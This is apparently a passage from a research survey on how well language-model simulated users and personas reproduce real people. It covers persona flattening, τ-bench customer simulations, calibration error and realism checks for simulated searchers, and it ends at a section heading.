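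When asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, the models often sounded like outsiders. Their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the border. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive, probably because identity made little difference to those answers.

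The models also made members of the same group too alike. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 100 times as the same identity, they typically covered only three of five possible positions. Models playing non-binary people often described how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One real participant, however, used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated.

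Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the flattening on the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely output. This explanation is doubtful. If 70% of the people in the training text say yes and 30% say no, a model gets the best training score by predicting yes with 70% probability and no with 30%, not by always predicting yes. The wide spread of answers from Ziaei's base model also suggests that later training causes much of the flattening.

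Their explanation for the outsider's view is more convincing. Labels mostly appear in text about people, while names appear next to what people write about themselves. In a small test that supports this, replacing the label "Black man" in the prompt with a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually moved the answers closer to those of real Black participants. Using names can't help with identities that a name doesn't reveal, such as impaired vision.

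Newer models may represent these groups more accurately, but the problem continued after 2023. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with people's descriptions of themselves, and found that the models overemphasized race.

Models don't stereotype on every task. In Xiao and colleagues' study, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the personas' judgments of 131 moral dilemmas. Some models gave nearly every persona the same judgment.

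### A fixed profile in changing situations

A customer may be patient in a chat window and curt on the phone. Most personas don't describe how a person's behavior changes with the setting, so the model fills it in. This can also cause user drift, an unintended change in who the simulated person is. Harry and Feng argue in *Personas Are Not People* that this is a basic limit of fixed personas.

They describe behaviour Y as the result of a person's stable traits τ, the identity I that a situation brings out (such as parent or employee), the situation X itself and random noise ε:

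Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε

The variance of Y then has three parts: differences between people, differences within each person across situations, and noise. Some of the differences within people are shared, for example if everyone is more formal at work. To isolate the rest, Harry and Feng subtract each person's average and each situation's average, then add back the overall average.

Suppose Ana's patience is 4 out of 5 in chat and 2 on the phone, while Ben's is 2 in chat and 4 on the phone. Ana and Ben both average 3, and so do chat and phone, so all the variation comes from how each person reacts to each situation. Part of Ana's reaction may be typical of people like her. Harry and Feng call the rest, which is hers alone, Δ.

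Their proof makes two main assumptions:

- The persona reveals nothing about Δ beyond what the person's type and demographics already reveal.
- The situation in which the person is observed reveals nothing more about Δ either.

The model receives only the persona and the situation, so its output cannot be correlated with Δ. A bigger model or a better prompt therefore cannot recover a person's individual reactions from a profile that contains no information about them.

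The proof doesn't justify the paper's broader claim that the limit holds "no matter how detailed the personas". A fixed profile could state that Ana is patient in chat but not on the phone, which is the information that the first assumption excludes. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's behaviour in several situations could break this assumption. The obstacle is therefore missing information, which a richer persona can supply.

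They also prove that if the persona and the situation reveal a small amount of information ε about Δ, the covariance between the simulated reactions and Δ is at most 4M²√(ε/2), where M is the largest possible size of a reaction. This limit is loose. If M is 2, the covariance can't exceed 4 in any case, and the limit is already 1.6 when ε is only 0.02.

Harry and Feng propose choosing an identity for each situation before the model acts. But the step that chooses it uses only the person's stored traits and the situation, so the final output still depends only on those two inputs and chance. If the stored traits reveal nothing about Δ, the same proof applies to their design.

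Many evaluators don't need to predict Δ. A simulated population can contain the right share of customers who are patient in chat and curt on the phone without identifying which real customers they are. The proof therefore doesn't explain variance collapse. Harry and Feng acknowledge that fixed personas could vary by a realistic amount and still fail to track individuals.

Their experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 give limited support to the new design. In posts by 1,667 Reddit users, differences between people made up about 1% of the variation in personality scores, compared with 91% for fixed personas and 29% for the new design. But software scored the wording of the real posts, while the model rated its personas directly, so some of the contrast may come from the measurement. Correlations with people's individual reactions averaged only 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for the new design.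 They were statistically significant on three of the five personality traits for fixed personas and on one for the new design, but the test was too imprecise to show which design did better.

The second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults about advertisements for a clinical trial. Both trusting and distrustful people tended to respond less favourably to an advertisement about blood pressure than people with neutral views of the healthcare system did. Harry and Feng checked whether each simulation reproduced the direction of six such differences. Fixed personas got five right, but got none right after the researchers added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme. The new design got two right, fewer than the three expected from guessing. It treated trust as a single scale that raises or lowers scepticism, so it could not easily make both trusting and distrustful people respond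 less favourably than neutral people.

### Asking for the distribution

The most direct remedy is to ask the model for the distribution of answers instead of having it play each person. In Jang and colleagues' test on 100 Pew questions, this reduced the total variation distance between the model's answers and the real ones from 0.46 to 0.22. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) likewise finds that instruction-trained models are better at estimating a distribution, while base models are better at imitating respondents.

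Özkan's direct estimates were also more accurate than his personas, by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. A statistical correction then reduced their excessive spread to 1.11 times the human standard deviation. But when he asked Qwen about subgroups, its estimates were less accurate than the national distribution it recalled.

This method only estimates a distribution, so it can't replace a simulated user, which has to hold a conversation. Özkan suggests estimating the distribution first and then giving each persona an answer that fits both its profile and the estimated distribution. This guarantees a spread of answers, but the answers will be wrong if the estimate is wrong.

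Another option, for studies that need a separate answer from each persona, is to vary the wording of the question and the order of the options between calls. Jang and colleagues found that this reduced the error by 21%, though it remained well above the error of the direct estimate. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that prompting a model to consider a range of views first also increases variety, but the improvement was not consistent across topics.

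### Richer backstories

Adding biographical detail often makes personas less distinct. When Özkan added backstories, the match to real survey answers fell by 10 to 11 points, and the spread shrank to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human standard deviation. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that as personas gained attributes, their representations inside the models moved closer together.

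A model may also use only a few of the details it is given. Xiao and colleagues gave each persona 26 attributes and asked it to introduce itself. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned gender, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class.

Long interviews with real people did improve simulations in the study of 1,052 Americans, which is consistent with these results. An interview adds facts about how a particular person thinks, which a model can't supply by inventing a backstory from what it already associates with the profile.

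### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, has produced conflicting results. Ziaei trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B on World Values Survey answers and tested it on six questions left out of the training data. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and the distributions of simulated answers moved closer to the real ones. But the spread of answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times the human level. The ratio was 0.70 to 0.87 in the Western countries but only 0.11 in Nigeria, so a simulated Nigerian public would seem almost unanimous.

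This happens partly because scoring by accuracy favors typical answers. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than ten of the eleven models Ziaei tested before fine-tuning. Mixing in answers from a model without instruction training raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62, but the spread for Nigeria still reached only 0.36.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on three large surveys, including the World Values Survey, and got more encouraging results. When the models were trained on more than about 3,000 human answers, the typical diversity of their answers was within 10% of the human level in all 12 combinations of model and survey. Training on fewer answers sometimes moved their diversity further from the human level.

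The training method may explain much of the disagreement. The second study trained models to reproduce human answers, which rewards them for matching how often people give each answer. Ziaei's most accurate model was instead trained to favor one respondent's answer over another's, which can exaggerate the differences between the answers' probabilities. When Ziaei trained a smaller model to reproduce answers directly, its spread fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

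The more encouraging result also shows less than it seems to. It is based on how often two answers match, so it can't distinguish a population that favours a policy 70% to 30% from one that opposes it 70% to 30%. Because it reports the median across questions and groups, a few groups could still be as badly flattened as the simulated Nigerians in Ziaei's study.

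## Do simulated users give the same verdict on an AI agent as real users?

Simulated users often give a different verdict from real users. On τ-bench, a customer service test, agents usually succeed more often with simulated customers than with real people, and the size of the gap depends on which model plays the customer. The overall success rate can also be about right even when the rates for easy and hard tasks are both wrong. Nobody knows yet whether simulated customers would rank τ-bench agents in the same order as real people would, because each of the two main studies had people talk to only one agent.

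### How τ-bench works

A τ-bench task starts with a written instruction that only the simulated customer sees. The agent gets a policy document, such as the shop's rules on returns, and software tools for looking up and changing records. In the retail tasks, the agent has 15 tools, 7 of which change the shop's database. The customer sees the agent's messages but not what it does with the tools.

In Mei Davis's task, the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should tell her that she would save $54.04 by returning the water bottle or $41.64 by exchanging the pet bed and office chair. She picks the return, the agent carries it out, and the model playing her sends a stop signal. Software then compares the database with the correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

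This scoring needs no human judge, but it works only if the instruction allows just one correct outcome. To achieve that, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent and reworded instructions that were ambiguous. A score of 1 still doesn't guarantee good service, because an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm passes despite breaking the shop's policy.

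A successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). This resembles real technical support, where the agent may have to talk someone through changing a setting on their phone.

### Where the customer changes the score

The final check covers only the agent's work, but the customer affects that work. If Mei Davis forgets to ask about both savings, the agent may never mention $41.64, in which case it fails. She could also choose the exchange by mistake or end the conversation before the agent has processed the return.

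Yao and colleagues describe similar cases. In one, the simulated customer accepted a lamp the agent recommended but didn't check its features first. It was the wrong lamp, so the agent failed. They argue that real customers make such mistakes too and that agents should cope with them. That's reasonable, but the score then depends on how often the simulated customer makes them.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven models taking turns as the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer.

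| Tasks | Lowest success rate (customer) | Highest success rate (customer) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 83.3% (Gemma 4 26B) | 96.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Airline | 64.0% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 92.0% (Qwen3.6-35B) |
| Retail | 58.8% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 88.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Banking | 41.2% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 45.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Each model played each task only once, but a difference of 30 points over 114 retail tasks is far too large to be chance.

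Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether the customers had followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one instruction. In one telecom task, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode and never did, but the agent passed. The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. As a result, the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation, but its success rate changed by only about 4 points on average, and not always upwards. Customers strayed from their goal less often, but this cut the success rate by about 52 points.

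Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria it was checking, and a person reviewed only a small sample. The study also measures how well simulated users obey instructions, which doesn't make them realistic, since many real customers give their phone number before anyone asks.

### Calibration error

Evaluators need more than the overall success rate to compare simulated and real customers properly. If an agent attempts 40 hard tasks and 60 medium ones, for example, the overall rate doesn't show how often it succeeded at each difficulty.

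| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hard | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 60 medium | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| All 100 | 56% | 54% | 2 points |

The overall rates are close because the errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Expected calibration error uses absolute differences, so the errors can't cancel. It is the sum of w × |h − s| over the groups of tasks, where w is a group's share of the total, h is the success rate with people and s is the rate with simulated customers. Here it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.10, or 10 points.

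A developer who saw only the overall rates would think the simulation was accurate to within two percentage points. She would then expect 12 of the medium tasks to fail with real customers, but 18 would.

The calibration error depends on how the evaluator groups the tasks. If all 100 were in one group, it would be 0.02. The error also doesn't show whether the simulation overestimates or underestimates the agent's success rate, so the evaluator has to report the success rates as well.

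### Real customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each completed four retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks came from a set of 18, with three at each of six difficulty levels. The researchers had set these levels by running GPT-4o against itself.

They also tested four models as the customer on all 115 retail tasks. The GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of customer alone changed the score by up to 9 points, which is often more than the gap between two competing agents.

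On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with real American users. The calibration error was 15.1 points, larger than the 4.8-point gap between those averages. The simulation underestimated success on tasks that the agent had always failed and overestimated it on tasks that the agent had passed three times out of five.

Some of this error would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty accurately. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the small number of runs would by itself produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points. The real spread is unknown, but a large part of the 15.1 points may come from the small number of runs rather than from differences between simulated customers and people.

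The differences between groups of people are more convincing. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). This gap was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. All the SAE speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

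Every comparison used the same simulated customer, so it was bound to match some groups better than others. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American English. Each group provided only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. Chance alone would typically put a measured success rate about 7 points off, so the order of the countries is uncertain. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

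Finally, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use words like "please" and "sorry" no more than once or twice per conversation. With this one added instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

The researchers report no rerun with the original prompt for comparison. A task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about 75% of the time on an identical rerun. If the true rates were spread evenly, about 11 of the 18 tasks would change level with no new instruction. Total successes fell only from 45 to 42 out of 90. So the test is better evidence that five runs can't establish a task's difficulty than that politeness affects it.

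### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 models with people, covering more tasks and using a newer agent. Their 451 American participants worked through all 165 retail and airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour, using simple features of the customer's messages:

- communication style, such as length and politeness
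- information, such as how much the customer reveals in the first two messages
- clarification, such as questions and expressions of doubt
- reaction to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

For each feature, the score is 200 × the smaller value ÷ the sum of the two values. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores 200 × 1 ÷ 30, or about 7. Because this formula compares averages, a set of identical customers could score 100 if they matched the average person.

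The fifth score measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth is 100 × (1 − calibration error).

| | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
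| Calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is near the bottom, but it is better calibrated than DeepSeek and as well calibrated as a second group of people. An evaluator who wanted accurate success rates would pick the wrong one of these two by relying on the index. A high index also doesn't rule out serious faults. A different team, Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and the company Arena, planted ten faults in a simulated user, and measures adapted from the index detected none of them.

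Simulated customers also give opinions, which tend to be too favourable. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, it scored the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale's length, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People often disagreed with τ-bench's own check as well. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is clearly right, because a customer can't see the database and may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card, while the check doesn't measure whether an agent was exhausting to deal with.

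### Excessive cooperation

Both studies found that simulated customers are more polite than real people. In Seshadri and colleagues' conversations, 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages contained words such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of the messages people wrote. In the larger study, the figures were 49.0% for customers simulated by GPT-4o and 15.3% for people.

Simulated customers are also easier to help. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the request in full sentences, said straight away that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

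Real users also get annoyed. When an agent pulled up the wrong airline booking, the human participant just repeated that it was the wrong reservation, whereas GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised and asked the agent for help.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that this cooperation creates an "easy mode" for agents. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people.

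Simulated customers' cooperativeness is well documented, but it may not be the main reason agents score higher with them. Jain and Sandhu found that giving information too early made little difference to whether GPT-5.5 succeeded. Real customers' mistakes may matter more. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with real customers and 40% of those with simulated ones. If real customers misread a request or forget part of it, the agent will fail more often with them, however polite they are.

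### More capable and newer models

More capable models don't reliably simulate customers more realistically. The User-Sim Index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But it fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for Claude Opus 4.

In one small test, better prompting didn't help either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Over 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as humans did, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

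The models in these two studies are all at least a generation old. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations to test newer models as simulated users. GPT-5.2, still the agent, had succeeded in 61% of those conversations. With no persona, the agent's success rate differed from this by 9 points when GPT-5.4 Mini simulated the users and by 21 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. Adding personas extracted from each simulated person's own conversations with chatbots increased these gaps to 11 and 32 points. The researchers' method, which learns from the differences between real and simulated messages, cut Gemini's gap to 12 points but left GPT-5.4 Mini's at 9.

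Even then, the simulations were poor at predicting which conversations would succeed. The best combination of model and method scored 0.62 on a measure where random guessing at the human success rate would score 0.50.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models. With GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash as the customer, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for real users. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% rate with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, part of the roughly 20-point gap could be due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

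The same doubt affects their more encouraging result. They trained a small model on human conversations to behave more like a user, and report that it and other purpose-built simulators came within about 10 points of the human rate. If real customers of the GPT-5.5 agent would succeed more than 63.6% of the time, these simulators might understate how often it succeeds.

A simulated user can lower an agent's score without being realistic. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field, Yue and colleagues (2026) cite UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, as evidence that realistic users expose weaknesses in assistants. Agents did score lower on τ-bench with UserLM than with human users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM's trouble following complex instructions. UserLM also sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In Kantharuban and Mueller's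 test, the success rate with UserLM differed from the human rate by 39 points.

### Do simulated customers make agents look better or worse?

The two main studies seem to disagree about the direction of the error.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| Success with Americans | 45.2% | 63.6% |
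| Success with simulated customers | 50.0% (GPT-4o) | Up to 77.8% (31 models) |
| Direction of the error | Too harsh on the hardest tasks, too lenient on medium ones | Usually too lenient overall |

Seshadri et al. and Zhou et al. both found that, on average, simulated customers make an agent look somewhat better than it is. They disagree about the hardest tasks, partly because they measured difficulty differently. Seshadri et al. compared the agent's results with people to the same five simulated runs they had used to pick the tasks, so on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, the results with people could only be equal or better. Zhou et al. based a task's difficulty on the average over all their simulators, so a few unlucky runs had much less effect.

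Chance in the selection probably isn't the whole explanation. If true success rates were spread evenly, the agent would succeed with people on about 14% of the tasks in the 0% group, but it succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. Some tasks may be hard specifically for simulated customers, for example because GPT-4o always misreads a sentence in the instruction.

The right correction depends on the simulator, the group of customers and the task, so a developer can't subtract the same number of points every time.

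### Paid role-players and faulty tasks

The people in both studies were role-playing too. They were paid to pretend they wanted a cheaper desk lamp, and Seshadri and colleagues told their participants to complete every request and not to make up information. A real customer knows what she bought and why she is unhappy with it, and she can give up. The human success rates are therefore only estimates of how an agent would do with a shop's actual customers.

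Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used real conversations instead of role-play. The dataset contains 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and the customer paid in 793 of them. Chen gave a language model the start of a conversation and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale, from resisting to deciding to buy. On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps closer for those who didn't. Among customers who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages were resistant, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones.

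Some difference in bias between buyers and non-buyers is unavoidable because the simulator doesn't know who will pay. Even a perfect simulator would, on average, seem too keen compared with a customer who is about to leave. But the simulated customers were too keen in both groups, which is consistent with the excessive cooperation on τ-bench. Telling the model that it could lose interest cut the overall bias to about a fifth of its original size, but made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too reluctant.

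Zhou and colleagues' human data has other weaknesses. They used GPT-5 to screen out careless participants, and in a check of 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Some rejected participants may have been confused in the ways real customers are. Participants could also see some of the agent's tool activity, which a simulated customer can't.

τ-bench itself contains errors. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail tasks, they traced 4 of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction and fixed them. Later audits found more problems in the tasks and the scoring. A fault that makes a task impossible lowers the success rate for people and models alike, so it does little harm to the comparison. An ambiguous instruction could affect them differently. Yao and colleagues refined the wording in trials with a simulated customer, so the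 instructions may be clearer to language models than to people.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that real people tested only one agent in each study. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated customers. The gap matters for ranking agents because a simulated customer who volunteers every detail gives an agent no chance to show that it asks good questions, and could make a careless agent look as good as a careful one.

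## Which checks show that a simulated user is a reliable tester?

The only direct check is to have real and simulated users test the same agents and see whether the scores and rankings agree. The human studies on τ-bench compared only the scores. Most other checks measure realism, which doesn't guarantee reliability, so they are mainly useful for ruling out bad simulators before an evaluator pays for a human study.

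### A detectable simulator that ranks well

Search engines are convenient for comparing realism with reliability because researchers already have large collections of human judgments about which documents answer which queries. *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used such judgments to rank ten search systems by quality, then checked whether four simulated searchers would produce the same ranking. The searchers are simple programs that decide which results to click.

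To measure realism, Zerhoudi trained a classifier to tell real search sessions from simulated ones, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did with questionnaires. The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) is 0.5 if it is guessing and 1 if it separates the two perfectly, so a lower AUC means a more realistic simulator.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so two rankings that disagree on one pair have a τ of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

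The table gives results for a research collection of search sessions (TREC) and a log of web searches (AOL). Click-depth distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of how far down the list of search results real and simulated users click.

| Simulated searcher | TREC: AUC | TREC: click-depth distance | TREC: τ | AOL: AUC | AOL: click-depth distance | AOL: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
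| Clicks by position and relevance | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Reads down the list until satisfied | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Clicks by position only | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Imitates a language model | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

On the TREC data, the searcher that imitates a language model was the easiest to detect and also ranked the systems best, getting one pair out of 45 wrong. It looks further down the list than the others, which probably helps because it sees more of what each system found. The most realistic searcher got five pairs wrong. On the AOL data, the classifier gave nearly the same score to a searcher that ranked the systems well and to one that ignored relevance and ranked them almost at random.

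Zerhoudi repeated this with six random seeds, giving 48 configurations. The correlation between the classifier's result and τ was only 0.09. Click-depth distance correlated more strongly with τ, at −0.43 overall and −0.75 on the AOL data. But it can also be misleading, since the two best testers in the TREC columns had the worst match on click depth. The 48 configurations are also weaker evidence than 48 independent ones would be, because they repeat only eight combinations of searcher and dataset.

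Zerhoudi created the artificial systems being ranked by mixing the correct relevance judgments with different amounts of random noise, so a searcher could not favour one design over another. The searcher that imitates a language model is also a stylised program, with longer queries and longer reading times. Its τ of 0.96 therefore shows that a tester can be unrealistic and still reliable, but it is little evidence of how well an actual language model would rank real search engines.

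### What a classifier detects

Suppose a shop's real chat logs record times to the millisecond and its simulated ones only to the second. A classifier could separate them perfectly without using anything the customers wrote. To detect this kind of mistake, Zerhoudi reports four control tests alongside the main score:

- Train a classifier only on which data fields are present. If it does well, it is detecting formatting.
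- Train one only on the sequence of actions, to see how much of the difference comes from behaviour.
- Remove session length, which could otherwise dominate the score.
- Shuffle the "real" and "simulated" labels. The AUC should fall to about 0.5.

Zerhoudi discards the main score if the AUC for formatting or shuffled labels is above about 0.55. All eight combinations in the table passed.

These controls can't show whether a genuine difference matters. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations between people and AI shopping assistants. Their classifier was 99% accurate at separating these from simulated conversations, but a much simpler program using only words and pairs of words reached 92%. Much of the difference is therefore in vocabulary, which a good shopping assistant may handle without trouble.

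The score also depends on what the classifier was trained on. Meshi and colleagues fine-tuned one simulator on human conversations and gave another only a prompt. Conversations from the fine-tuned simulator got an average human-likeness score of 0.00 out of 1 from a classifier trained on that simulator, but 0.96 from a classifier trained only on the prompted one. So a high human-likeness score may just mean that the classifier wasn't trained on that kind of simulator.

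Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, took more care to show that their classifier was strong enough. They fine-tuned a small language model to write like the users in a set of search conversations, which reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.88 to 0.45. No prompt they tried brought it much below 0.85. A second classifier also could not separate the fine-tuned model's messages from real ones (0.51), although it could tell real messages from slightly more polite versions of them (0.99).

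Three people then tried to pick out the simulated user. Each succeeded in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the prompted simulator, but in 4 to 11 with the fine-tuned one. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers, and 4 is far too few to be chance, so at least one person could apparently see a difference and consistently mistook the simulated user for the real one. This counts against Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that people can't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user.

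### When realism changes the result

The added realism did not change how AutoSim ranked search systems. AutoSim uses a separate language model to judge whether search results are relevant, and this model ranked twelve systems much as human judges did. The rank correlation (τ) was 0.66 on data from 2023 and 0.91 on data from both 2024 and 2025. Removing the persona did not reduce the agreement. Systems of similar quality were harder to rank. For the six closest in 2023, τ fell to 0.33, so about a third of the pairs were ordered differently from the human ranking.

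Realism affected the estimate of a search system's quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran the same keyword search on real and simulated users' messages. They scored the results with nDCG, which is 0 if nothing relevant appears and 1 if the results are in the best possible order.

| Author of the message | Average score, 2024 data |
|---|---|
| Real user | 0.02 |
| Prompted simulator | 0.15 |
| Simulator told to be brief | 0.10 |
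| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.03 |

Real users' messages retrieved nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those cases, the fine-tuned simulator's messages retrieved something relevant 14% of the time and the prompted simulator's did so 57% of the time, so an evaluator using the prompted simulator would miss most of the failures.

The gap might be smaller with a better search system, because people leave out what they have already said and a keyword search can't fill it in. On the 2023 data, rewriting messages so that they made sense on their own raised the keyword search's score from 0.09 to 0.23. On a smaller set of 2023 messages, no simulator had a detectable bias. The "real users" were also the benchmark's organisers, who wrote the messages. Even so, the results suggest that an evaluator who needs a success rate should worry more about realism than one who only needs a ranking.

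### Simulators trained on human chats

Most language models are trained to be assistants, which may be why they are so cooperative when they simulate users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM to write the user's side instead. They used 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, each paired with a short summary of what the user wanted. The model learned to predict the user's messages and when the user would end the conversation.

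Software for detecting AI-written text rated UserLM's opening messages as 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. As the assistant, GPT-4o averaged 74.6% on 65 maths and coding tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did.

Naous and colleagues call the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what real users would produce. UserLM's faults may explain part of the drop, as they may have on τ-bench. It passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also often added its own demands, such as forbidding some of Python's built-in functions. An assistant may fail such a conversation even if it would have done well with a real user.

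*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind GroupPersona) offers a more detailed way to find such faults. Its framework, realsim, compares 1,000 real chats in 16 domains with simulated chats about the same tasks. It compares whole populations rather than individual chats, on eight dimensions: the user's requests, feedback, emotions, personal details, knowledge, message length, language and errors.

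The prompted simulators caused less friction than real users and gave much more praise. The total variation distance from real users in types of feedback was 0.45 for GPT-4o mini, about 0.27 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for UserLM. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation and UserLM wrote 90, but GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a persona tailored to the task.

UserLM was the closest overall, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Some of the real chats come from the collection Naous and colleagues used to train it, and Liu and colleagues had it rewrite any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. It also failed to reproduce some differences between domains. For example, people who want help with a job application often mention former clients or colleagues, but UserLM did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulated users make chatbots look too good, but they did not measure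 whether the differences between simulated and real users change a chatbot's score.

### A deliberately bad assistant

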